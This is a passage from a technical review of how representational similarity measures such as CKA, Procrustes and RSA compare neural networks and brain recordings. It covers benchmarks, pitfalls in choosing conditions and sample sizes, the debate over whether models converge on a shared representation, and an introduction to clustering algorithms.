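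Both tests assume that the seed doesn't matter. Ding and colleagues measured differences in accuracy instead of relying on that assumption. They used the most accurate representation in a set as a reference, and calculated each other representation's distance from it and how much lower its accuracy was. The Spearman correlation between the distances and the accuracy gaps shows how well a similarity measure tracks function.

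| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | matching questions to answers (decoder) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer | sentiment (decoder) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | sentiment (decoder) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | misleading sentence pairs (whole model) | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonyms (whole model) | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
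| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | numbers (whole model) | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes distance ranked first in only one row but second in all the others, and Ding and colleagues favour it for this consistency. Its average is only slightly higher than those of the other measures (0.580, against 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA).

The results in the row on misleading sentence pairs undermine the original specificity test. The 100 models in that row were all fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT. They performed similarly on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures detected some of this difference, even though they compared the models' activations on ordinary sentences. A measure that responds to the seed may therefore be detecting a real difference in how the models behave.

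None of the measures is much use in the last two rows. The same was true of 100 image networks trained from different seeds. Their accuracy on corrupted photographs varied, but its correlation was only 0.060 with Procrustes distance and 0.041 with CKA.

CKA can also err in the other direction. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found that in many cases they could easily change its value without substantially changing how a network behaved. They attribute this to CKA's sensitivity to outliers and to transformations that leave classes linearly separable. Network Y can illustrate both. Its four inputs lie at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If we move only the first, to (10, 10), the sign of each unit still gives the correct value of A and B for every input, so a next layer that used only the signs would produce the same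 output. But the CKA between the old and new activations is 500 / (5.66 × 161.5) ≈ 0.55.

### Six tests and 24 measures

Ding and colleagues' main comparison covered only three measures. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, put 24 through six tests, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (data about items and the links between them). The tests ask whether a measure can do the following:

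- give lower similarity to networks whose accuracies differ more, when only the seed varies
- do the same for networks whose individual predictions differ more
- separate networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on partly or wholly random ones
- separate networks by how reliably an artificial shortcut in their training data gave away the label
- separate networks by how heavily their training inputs were altered to make them robust
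- give lower similarity to layers of one network that are further apart

The score is a correlation for the tests on accuracy, predictions and layers. For the tests that separate groups of networks, the score is the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pair of networks from the same group is more similar than every pair from different groups.

No measure did best across text, images and graphs. CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The Jaccard overlap of nearest neighbours, which few people use, did best overall for images. Size-normalised Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the top half, much as Ding and colleagues would have expected.

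The detailed results for one network and dataset of each kind are just as uneven. PWCCA put the layers of BERT and of a graph network in perfect order (1.00) but scored 0.11 on the image network ResNet18. CKA, like several other measures, separated the ResNet18 models perfectly by their shortcuts, but it scored only 0.38 on the same test with BERT, where the highest score was 0.64. Checking that CKA could detect shortcuts in image networks would therefore not have justified relying on it for BERT.

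Preprocessing also affected the scores. The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale the activations to the same overall size. The unscaled version scored 0.86 at separating BERT models by how random their training labels were, while the scaled version scored 0.49. At tracking differences between the predictions of graph networks, the unscaled version scored −0.18 and the scaled version 0.63.

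Some of these low scores may be due to the tests rather than the measures. Klabunde and colleagues confirmed from validation performance that their networks had learned what they were meant to learn for each test, but they accept that networks that behave identically could still work differently inside. The accuracy test is also demanding, because it uses ten networks per dataset that differ only in their seed. In the detailed results, no measure's correlation with differences in accuracy exceeded 0.42.

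### Behaviour or model family

How good a similarity measure is also depends on which differences it should reflect. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested how well measures reflect differences in behaviour. They used 19 image networks, including untrained versions of four architectures, and 20 sets of images. For each set, they trained a linear readout on every network's activations, mostly from the layer just before the output. They then compared the readouts' decisions on held-out images and calculated how well each similarity measure agreed with these comparisons across all pairs of networks.

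Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, chose family membership instead. They compared 35 trained image networks from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training had used labels. Their main score is

d′ = (mean similarity within families − mean similarity between families) / √(½(σ²within + σ²between))

where σ² is the variance of the similarities within or between families. A higher d′ means that a measure separates the families more cleanly.

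| Measure | Agreement with behaviour (mean r) | Separation of families (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 | 3.03 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | not tested |
| RSA | 0.53 | 3.95 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 | 2.02 |
| Canonical correlation | 0.22 | not tested |
| Soft matching | not among the top three | 3.59 |

Soft matching pairs individual units across the two networks, and can split a unit's match among several others when the networks have different widths. Procrustes does better than RSA and soft matching on behaviour but worse than both on families. Soft matching's lead over Procrustes on families is less certain than the d′ values suggest, because the two almost tie, at 0.899 and 0.898, on a score that uses only the ranking of the similarities.

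The two studies used different networks and somewhat different versions of RSA, which may explain part of the reversal. But Bo and colleagues found a similar reversal within a single set of networks. Procrustes separated trained from untrained networks with a d′ of 3.73, while soft matching was the best at separating architectures, with a d′ of 1.61. Behaviour differed much more between trained and untrained networks than between architectures. Even the weakest behavioural comparison separated trained from untrained networks with a d′ of 1.68, whereas the best one separated architectures with a d′ of only 0.61. A measure that is good at telling convolutional networks from transformers scores higher on Wu and colleagues' criterion, but much of what it detects hardly affects behaviour in these tests.

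Linear predictivity did poorly on both criteria. Bo and colleagues suggest that its mapping is too flexible, since it gave high scores when predicting the activations of untrained networks from those of trained ones. They still consider it valuable when the goal is prediction, as in controlling neurons' activity.

Bo and colleagues' behavioural ranking is based on linear readouts. This favoured CKA, because Harvey and colleagues' work implies that CKA is itself an average of agreement between linear decoders. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that another way of reading out behaviour, such as one that uses only a few units, could give different results.

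The other qualification is that, according to *Contravariance Theory*, the untrained networks favour RSA and CKA, which react strongly to the differences between random and trained weights. The paper predicts that, among networks that all perform a hard task well, penalised linear regression would track behaviour better than either. Repeating the study without the untrained networks would be a reasonable first test of this prediction.

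Family membership is also an imperfect standard. Wu and colleagues say they relied on the intuition that networks in the same family should resemble each other, and that networks from different families may sometimes develop similar representations. A measure that correctly gives such networks a high similarity score would do worse on the test.

### High scores from different features

Two systems can have a high similarity score even though they work differently. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one image network on ordinary photographs in ten classes, and others on the same photographs with one pixel altered, whose position indicated the class. The networks trained on the altered photographs classified test images perfectly with the pixel but did little better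 than chance without it, so they had learned to use the pixel and ignore the rest of the image.

The RSA score between the ordinary network and a pixel network depended on where the pixels were. When classes that the ordinary network placed far apart also had pixels far apart, the score was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions had no relation to the ordinary network's distances, or the opposite relation. On photographs without the pixel, the score was low for all the pixel networks.

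For example, suppose an ordinary network places cats at 0, dogs at 1 and ships at 5 on a single axis. The squared distances are 1 for cats and dogs, 25 for cats and ships, and 16 for dogs and ships. A second network outputs only the horizontal position of a pixel. If the pixel is at 0 for cats, 1 for dogs and 5 for ships, the distances are the same and the RSA score is 1. If we swap the pixel positions for dogs and ships, the second network's distances become 25, 1 and 16, and the score falls to −282 / 294 ≈ −0.96, even though the network still does the same thing.

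Dujmović and colleagues got a similar result with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. A network that relied entirely on small patches added to the images matched the recordings as well as one that had learned from ordinary photographs.

In these experiments, the researchers chose the positions of the pixels and patches to fit the distances they wanted to imitate. The experiments therefore show that a high score can be misleading, but not how often it is. Dujmović and colleagues argue that ordinary image sets have a similar structure. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture, so a network that used only texture could arrange the classes much like one that used only shape. This is plausible for broad divisions such as animals and vehicles. A researcher who suspects this can test the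 networks on images in which shape and texture are not correlated.

### Raising a score directly

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random numbers step by step, rather than training a network, to make them more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains according to one measure at a time. As the numbers changed, they checked how well a linear decoder could recover information about the monkey's task from them, such as whether the animal had to attend to colour or motion.

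For recordings from the frontal eye field, CKA and ordinary linear regression without held-out data gave scores close to their maximum of 1 even while the decoder did worse on the data being compared with the recordings than on the recordings themselves. Testing regression on held-out data and penalising large weights made it more reliable, but a high score still did not guarantee that the compared data contained the task information.

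The threshold for a good score also differed between measures and between recordings. Cloos and colleagues looked for the score at which a decoder could extract 90% of the task information in the recordings. For one set of recordings, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. With angular Procrustes, a score above 0.5 was enough for recordings from prefrontal cortex, but recordings from the frontal eye field required more than 0.8.

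The order in which the numbers came to resemble the recordings helps to explain this. They first matched the direction of greatest variance. With Procrustes, they matched directions with less variance fairly early, but with CKA they did so only once the score was already high. Networks X and Z, for example, have a CKA of 0.999 despite the missing property. Their Procrustes angle is 11.3 degrees. On a scale where 0 degrees scores 1 and 90 degrees scores 0, that is 0.87, which is still high but makes the loss easier to notice.

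Training may seldom produce anything like these adjusted random numbers, but they do prove that a high CKA alone can't establish that a model has the task information found in a brain. Cloos and colleagues also compared trained recurrent networks with two sets of recordings. Different measures gave different rankings, and different results on whether the networks did better than simple baselines.

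### The same distances from differently organised units

Similarity measures also missed a difference that Bertram and colleagues trained into digit-recognition networks. The researchers added a training objective that groups units by the digit to which they respond most and makes the response patterns within each group more similar. Accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at about 98.5% however strongly they applied it. At the strength they studied most closely, a Procrustes-based score was 0.941, compared with 0.950 between ordinary networks. With 20 networks of each kind, this difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in RSA and CKA.

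The connections between units had changed much more. In the second convolutional layer, a measure of how strongly units that prefer the same digit connect to each other rose from 0.277 to 0.501. The specialised networks also relied on more separate sets of units for different digits.

It is less clear that the reorganisation caused the specialised networks' lower accuracy on blurred digits, because the extra objective could have affected training in other ways.

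In a second experiment, Bertram and colleagues selected small groups of neurons from recordings of mouse retina and visual cortex. A well-chosen 5% of the neurons had close to the maximum similarity to the full population on all the measures. Similarity stayed high whether the selected neurons covered the whole range of response types or came from a few clusters, except when measured by the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier. In one set of recordings, that accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when the neurons came from a few clusters.

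### When a measure is at fault

Bertram and colleagues say that their results on RSA and CKA "delimit what those metrics can support", but they don't conclude that the metrics are invalid. RSA and CKA don't need to detect specialised units if the question is whether the digits are equally far apart in both networks. Similarly, for the pixel networks, RSA correctly showed that the distances matched on those images, but it would be a mistake to infer that the networks used the same features.

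This reply is right, but it requires researchers to state their question before computing the score. Otherwise, they can dismiss almost any failure as a difference that didn't matter. Many people who compare networks with brains do want to know whether the two work in the same way, and for them the pixel networks are a serious problem.

The defence also fails when a measure misses the difference a researcher cares about. Someone using CKA to check whether a compressed layer still supports sentiment classification would detect the damage much too late. All the measures that Ding and colleagues tested would be almost useless for predicting which of several models will fail on sentences about numbers.

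### Correcting for scale and duplicated units

If a measure is sensitive to differences that are irrelevant to the question, one remedy is to remove those differences before comparing networks. *Contravariance Theory* develops this remedy for RSA and CKA, using networks with common nonlinear units. It splits the table of similarities between inputs into a core, contributed by the units a minimal version of the network would need, and a remainder, contributed by redundant units. The core still depends on the scale of each needed unit and the number of copies of it.

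The simpler of the paper's two corrections, called the axis quotient, works as follows:

1. Reduce the layer to its essential units by merging duplicates and removing units that add nothing to the function.
2. Write each remaining unit's activations over all inputs as a column f, and compute ffᵀ / ‖f‖². This is the unit's own table of similarities between inputs, scaled so that its size no longer matters.
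3. Average these tables, which gives every essential unit an equal vote, and correlate the result with the other network's average.

If we treat the units in the small networks as essential, 5a and a give the same table after step 2, so the RSA score between X and Y rises from 0.53 to 1. A layer with 25 copies of a and one b would also score 1 with X or Y. Z has only a, and its score with X falls from 0.999 to 0.5 because of the missing property. X is now more similar to Y than to Z by this measure, whereas before the correction it was more similar to Z.

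Counting every essential unit equally may exaggerate the importance of one that has little effect on the output. The second correction instead weights each unit by the resources needed to produce it and how strongly the next layer uses it. The researcher has to decide how to measure those resources, for example by the size of the activations or of the weights.

*Contravariance Theory* proves that the axis quotient gives a score of 1 when linear maps relate two networks exactly at two adjacent layers and the paper's conditions on minimality hold. Ordinary RSA has no such guarantee. The paper doesn't test whether the corrections reduce disagreements between measures in practice, which it leaves for later work, and finding the essential units of a large network will be much harder than in this example. In transformers, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status,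 so a researcher would have to apply the method to the units or attention heads inside each block.

The correction also does not suit every purpose. It would not reveal that the pixel networks' match is misleading, because that match comes from the choice of images. It discards the information about scale that Kornblith and colleagues want to keep for studying how networks learn.

*Contravariance Theory* suggests that researchers should stop looking for the right measure. Its theorems imply that minimal networks trained on a sufficiently hard task will resemble each other down to individual units, so loose and strict comparisons should lead to the same conclusion. How close real networks and brains come to being minimal is still an open question. The failures in these tests are a good reason not to assume that the choice of measure is unimportant, though they don't refute the theorems, since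 some of the networks were untrained or had learned only to recognise digits.

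## Inputs, grouping and sample size in similarity comparisons

Before computing a similarity measure, a researcher has to choose the inputs, decide whether each row of the activation matrix holds the activations for one input or the average over several, and pick the layers to compare. The inputs and their grouping into rows make up the condition set. A measure's invariances cannot undo these choices, because the choices determine the matrix that the measure is applied to.

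The small networks X, Y and Z show how much grouping can affect similarity scores. With four separate inputs, linear CKA is 0.735 between X and Y and 0.999 between X and Z. Averaging the inputs that share A cancels out the values of b in every network, so both scores become 1 and neither reveals that Z lacks b. Averaging the inputs that share B makes X and Y identical but reduces both of Z's rows to zero, so its CKA with the others is undefined.

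Machine-learning researchers often give each image or sentence its own row. Neuroscientists usually average over repeated trials, and people who study categories, such as object classes or speech sounds, average over all the examples in each category.

### Vowels as a test case

Showing that a choice makes a result wrong, rather than just different, requires knowing how the conditions ought to be arranged. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, found that this is known for vowels. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, track the height of the tongue and how far back it is, and phoneticians have used them to plot vowels since the 1950s. Standard signal processing estimates the formants from a recording without using any of the models under comparison, so the distances between vowels on this plot can serve as an independent reference.

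The recordings covered 15 languages with between 5 and 28 vowel categories each. For every category, Khaous and Wisniewski averaged a model's activations over all the recorded examples. They then used RSA with Spearman's correlation to compare the distances between categories with the distances between formants. They did this for 27 representations, with the following median scores across languages:

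| Representations | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained speech and audio models | 8 | 0.900 |
| Spectral features computed without learning | 3 | 0.854 |
| Neural audio codecs (networks that compress sound) | 4 | 0.842 |
| Raw formant measurements | 1 | 0.757 |
| Untrained networks with random weights | 9 | 0.502 |
| An image model given pictures of the sound, in two versions | 2 | 0.330 |

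The comparison tested the claim that pretrained models recover the arrangement of vowels better than spectral features do. Their median scores differ by 0.047, about 9% of the distance between the untrained networks and a perfect score. Two halves of the recordings gave almost the same reference distances (median reliability 0.997), but any consistent error by the formant software would appear in both halves.

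### Which categories, and how many

The English data has 28 categories, enough to test the effect of choosing fewer. Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random subsets of each size and measured the gap between one pretrained model, HuBERT-Large, and one set of spectral features.

| Categories compared | Mean gap | Standard deviation across subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
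| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 | 0.059 | only one set |

Two analysts who each picked five categories at random would report gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, more than twice the average size of the effect they were trying to measure (0.0545). The number of categories hardly changed the mean gap.

The number of categories still matters. The standard deviation at 20 categories is about a sixth of its value at 5, and by 12 categories it is smaller than the gap. Part of this decline is inevitable, because any two subsets of 20 out of 28 must share at least 12 categories. Even so, a study with few conditions is much more vulnerable to an unlucky selection of them. Spanish has only five categories in this data, which give ten distances, so Spearman's correlation can change only in steps of about 0.012.

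Random subsets may also include selections that no linguist would make. When Khaous and Wisniewski kept only subsets about as spread out as the vowels of real languages, the standard deviation at five categories fell from 0.144 to 0.113, which is still twice the size of the effect. Four statistics describing how a subset covers the vowel plot explained only about 10% of the variation in the gap. They therefore recommend that researchers list every category instead of summarising the set.

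### Merging categories and discarding short vowels

Analysts often merge categories because fine distinctions are hard to measure reliably. Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into 12, following a standard scheme for comparing accents. Every score rose, by 0.077 on average, but the six weakest representations gained 0.123 and the six strongest only 0.028. A strong pretrained model's lead over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. Merging probably helps weak models more because it removes the fine distinctions they are worst at. Someone who reports only the scores for merged categories will underestimate what training contributed.

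Another common step is to discard very short vowels, whose formants are hard to estimate. Khaous and Wisniewski varied the minimum length from 0 to 100 milliseconds for eight of the representations. In Polish, the only language in which the spectral features were ahead, their lead shrank from 0.047 to 0.002.

They had predicted that the filter would affect the comparison most in Russian, which shortens many unstressed vowels. Russian did lose the most data, but the effect on the comparison was larger in three other languages. Across the 15 languages, how much the filter skewed the mix of categories correlated only weakly (0.118) with its effect on the comparison. Repeating the comparison with other thresholds is therefore necessary, even when it is known what the filter removes.

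### Choosing the best layer

Many studies compare every layer and report the best one, which favours deep models. HuBERT-Large has 25 sets of activations to choose from, while a set of spectral features has one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that choosing the best layer inflated the pretrained models' advantage by about 0.026, or 46% of the median advantage of 0.0564 in that analysis.

They found a larger effect with images of simple shapes, where the reference is exact because a program generated the images from known properties.

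| Representation | Best layer | Same relative depth | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.731 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| CLIP | 0.649 | 0.466 | 0.561 |
| DINOv2 | 0.629 | 0.448 | 0.530 |
| Raw pixels | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

One of the three trained models beats the raw pixels when each model is scored at its best layer. None does when all models are compared at the same relative depth, though this can be unfair to the trained models because they may represent a property at different depths. The leave-one-out rule allows each model its own layer, and the raw pixels still beat all three.

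### How much the measure mattered

Khaous and Wisniewski also ranked the representations by RSA, linear CKA and a Procrustes score. The correlations between the rankings were:

| Measures compared | All 27 representations | 16 without the controls |
|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.969 | 0.868 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.967 | 0.909 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.944 | 0.779 |

The controls (the untrained networks and the image model) differ so much from the other models that they account for a large part of the agreement between the RSA and Procrustes rankings of all 27. For English alone, the two rankings of the 16 models that are not controls correlated at only 0.635.

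According to the paper's subtitle, what you compare matters more than how you compare it. This holds for the size of the gap at five categories, but not for the order of the models at 14. Two random selections of 14 English categories gave rankings of the 16 models that correlated at 0.838, so changing the categories changed the order less than switching from RSA to Procrustes did. With five categories, the correlation between selections was only 0.313.

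Khaous and Wisniewski also measured the effect of each choice as a percentage of the range from an untrained network's score to a perfect score, using selections of 14 categories. Changing the selection moved the gap by 10.7% of that range, the length filter by 8.6%, merging by 8.3% and the type of distance by 7.2%. The confidence intervals for the last three include 10.7%, so it isn't certain that the selection of categories matters most.

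These effects may differ in size in other domains. The results on selecting and merging categories come only from English, and outside speech, Khaous and Wisniewski tested only the choice of layer. Grouping matters only when a row averages several inputs, but every comparison requires choosing which inputs to include.

### Many units and few inputs

With few inputs, even two unrelated networks can get a high CKA score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain this by considering two layers, with p and q units, whose activations are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Let C be the table of covariances between their units, estimated from n inputs. The expected value of ‖C‖², which is the numerator of CKA up to a constant, is

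pq / (n − 1)

Each covariance is close to zero, but its square averages 1/(n − 1), and there are pq squares to add up. If both layers have d units, dividing by the expected size of the denominator gives a CKA of roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.89 for 8,192 units. With 1,024 units, the score falls to 0.09 at about 10,000 inputs.

In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each input's inner product with itself is far larger than its inner product with any other input. The tables of inner products for two unrelated networks therefore both have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which CKA counts as agreement. The effect also raises CKA between related networks. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs and a fixed true similarity, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

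Width affects some similarity measures more than others. Procrustes similarity rises with width much as CKA does, whereas RSA stays near zero for unrelated networks. For such networks, the expected overlap of k nearest neighbours (the share of the k that both networks have in common) is k/(n − 1) at any width, where n is the number of inputs. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

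The debiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonal. Let K and L be the two tables of inner products with their diagonals set to zero, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of their rows. The numerator becomes

[ Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σᵢ kᵢ)(Σᵢ lᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2/(n − 2)) Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ ] / (n(n − 3))

The second and third terms replace centring. Applying the same formula to K with itself and to L with itself gives the two parts of the denominator. For X and Y, the debiased score is 0.53 instead of 0.735. In this example, the debiased score equals the RSA score computed with Pearson's correlation.

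A permutation baseline works for any measure and needs no special formula:

1. Compute the score s for the two matrices.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that its inputs no longer match the other's, and compute the score again. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles.
3. Find the threshold τ, the 95th percentile of all these scores, including s.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

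A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52 becomes 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17. Identical representations still score 1.

The same shuffling method can correct for picking the best pair of layers. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 1,000 would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of four would average only about one. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The researcher has to apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and record the best score it produces, because calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result.

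Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from the same video are not, so a researcher would have to keep them together. Shuffling also uses a fixed set of conditions, so it would not have revealed that choosing different vowels changes the gap.

### Do networks converge on one representation?

Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They used 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the ten images nearest to the image in a vision model and the ten captions nearest to the caption in a language model, then counted how many matched. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. With CKA, however, they saw only "a very weak trend", according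 to a passage quoted in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026).

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the best-matching layers as Huh and colleagues had done. Some models had layers with eight times as many units as there were inputs. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability. The Procrustes row covers a smaller set of models.

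| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that convergence in global structure largely disappears, while convergence in local neighbourhoods remains. They call this local convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It weakens the original claim without refuting it, since two networks with the same global structure would also have the same neighbourhoods. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance by both kinds of measure. The growth of global similarity with capability mostly disappeared, though correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 suggest that some of it may remain. Huh and colleagues' main evidence, the neighbour overlap, barely changed.

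Gröger and colleagues also argue that the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are. Their evidence is that a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs showed no similarity after calibration. This evidence is weak because so few pairs counted as close that the raw scores were already near 1, so the measure could hardly have detected any agreement.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tested the point more directly. They object that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways, since neighbour overlap is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours, while CKA is global and uses numerical values. To separate these differences, they built a global measure that does not compare numerical values. It connects all the inputs in each network by the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum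 spanning tree, and counts the links that both trees share. After calibration, the overlap between trees also grew with capability.

They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on its distances D and D′ in the two networks, after rescaling:

w = exp(−|log D − log D′| / τ)

Here τ sets how strict the comparison is. As the comparison became stricter, similarity fell and its growth with capability flattened, both locally and globally. The standard is demanding, though. At τ = 0.01, which the paper calls moderate, distances that differ by 1% get a weight of 0.37 and distances that differ by 10% get almost none, so two networks could have quite similar distances and still get a low similarity score.

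The evidence for global agreement can also be disputed. A minimum spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour, so much of the tree is local. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the shared links mostly repeat the overlap of single nearest neighbours. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance, but were not shown to increase with model size.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether even the local agreement reflects similarity in detail. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 inputs, and in such a small set the nearest picture to a car may be any other car. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million inputs instead, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they raised the number of neighbours to 150,000, or 1% of the larger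 set. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. The increase in overlap with language-model strength also levelled off in recent models.

*From Plato to Aristotle* replies that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because keeping ten neighbours in a larger set makes the test stricter. Koepke and colleagues agree that the test becomes stricter, but report that the overlap between models of the same modality stayed stable when they enlarged the set in the same way. Set size alone therefore doesn't explain the fall. Agreement on coarse groupings stays well above chance in all these tests. Even on the original 1,024 inputs, though, the vision and language models shared only 1.35 of ten neighbours on average.

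### Noise and the amount of training data

The similarity of two networks also depends on the data used to train them. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained identical networks on separate noisy samples of the same task. "Sample size" in the title means the number of training examples, not the number of inputs in the comparison.

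In the simplest case, the correct output is a weighted sum of d input values plus noise, and the networks are linear. Let S be the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise) and α the number of training examples divided by d. Under some simplifying assumptions, the correlation between the directions that the two hidden layers learn is

- S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) if α is greater than 1
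- αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) if α is less than 1

With S = 5, the correlation is 0.36 at α = 0.5, zero at α = 1 and 0.83 at α = 2. More training data can therefore make two networks less alike before it makes them more alike. The correlation is lowest at the interpolation threshold, where a network has just enough parameters to fit every training example, including the noise. Away from that threshold, less noise always makes the networks more alike.

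Umar and Laio measured similarity by how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts which inputs are close to it in the other. The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks, although their similarity did not fall to zero at the threshold, and in image classifiers trained with some deliberately wrong labels. When there were more training examples than parameters, networks trained with different amounts of noise had nearly the same test error but differed in how similar their representations were, so similarity did not simply follow performance.

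If newer models resemble each other more than older ones did, the reason could be cleaner or more plentiful training data, not greater capability in itself. Umar and Laio did not compare image models with language models, so it is still unknown whether training data explain any of the trend toward convergence that Huh and colleagues reported.

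## What clustering algorithms count as a cluster

In the vowel comparisons, phoneticians had already supplied the categories. Researchers often have no such list and use a clustering algorithm to find the groups. Each algorithm has its own definition of a cluster, set by the quantity it minimises or the steps it carries out. These definitions give different clusters even for twelve points on a line, placed at each whole number from 0 to 9 and at 12 and 13.

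### Five criteria

**K-means** looks for k centres a₁, …, aₖ and an assignment γ of points to centres that minimise

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − a_γ(i)‖²

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Pick k starting centres.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of its points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no assignment changes.

With k = 2, the split of the twelve points with the lowest total squared distance to the cluster means puts 0–6 in one cluster and 7, 8, 9, 12 and 13 in the other, for a total of 54.8. Splitting at the gap between 9 and 12 gives a total of 83, because many of the points from 0 to 9 are then far from their cluster's mean.

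**Agglomerative clustering** starts with every point as its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters. The linkage rule defines "closest". Single linkage uses the smallest distance between a point in one cluster and a point in the other, complete linkage the largest, and average linkage the mean. Ward's rule picks the merge that raises the k-means total least. The merges form a tree, called a dendrogram, which the researcher cuts at some height. On the twelve points, single linkage merges across the gap last, so a cut into two clusters gives 0–9 and 12–13.

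**DBSCAN** defines clusters by density, using a radius ε and a minimum count m. A core point has at least m points within ε, counting itself. Core points within ε of each other share a cluster, other points within ε of a core point join its cluster, and the rest are noise. With ε = 1.5 and m = 2, DBSCAN gives the same clusters as single linkage on the twelve points. With m = 3, it returns one cluster and labels 12 and 13 as noise.

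HDBSCAN replaces the fixed radius with a range of densities. It first computes each point's core distance c(x), which is the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour. It then replaces every distance d(x, y) with the largest of c(x), c(y) and d(x, y), and builds a single-linkage tree from the results. It ignores splits that separate only a few points, and keeps the clusters that persist longest as the density threshold rises.

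**Spectral clustering** turns the data into a graph whose links have weights wᵢⱼ that are larger for more similar points. A common objective, the normalised cut, is

Σⱼ cut(Cⱼ) / vol(Cⱼ)

where cut(Cⱼ) is the total weight of the links leaving cluster Cⱼ and vol(Cⱼ) is the total weight of all links attached to its points. Minimising this exactly is impractical for large graphs. The algorithm instead computes k eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which give each point k new coordinates, and usually runs k-means on those.

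**A mixture model** treats the data as random draws from a density

f(x) = Σⱼ πⱼ f(x; θⱼ)

in which component j, often a bell curve with its own mean and covariance, produces a share πⱼ of the points. The fitting procedure alternates between computing the probability that each point came from each component and re-estimating the components with those probabilities as weights. It looks for the parameters with the highest likelihood, and each component then counts as a cluster.

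### Shapes that separate the algorithms

| Data | Succeeds | Fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ball inside a wide ring | single linkage | k-means | k-means can only draw a straight boundary between two centres |
| Two round groups joined by a thin line of points | k-means | single linkage | the line lets single linkage merge the groups through a chain of short steps |
| Two dense groups with stray points around them | DBSCAN | single linkage cut into two | the most distant stray can become a cluster of its own |
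| Two dense groups close together and one sparse group | HDBSCAN | DBSCAN | a radius wide enough for the sparse group merges the dense ones |
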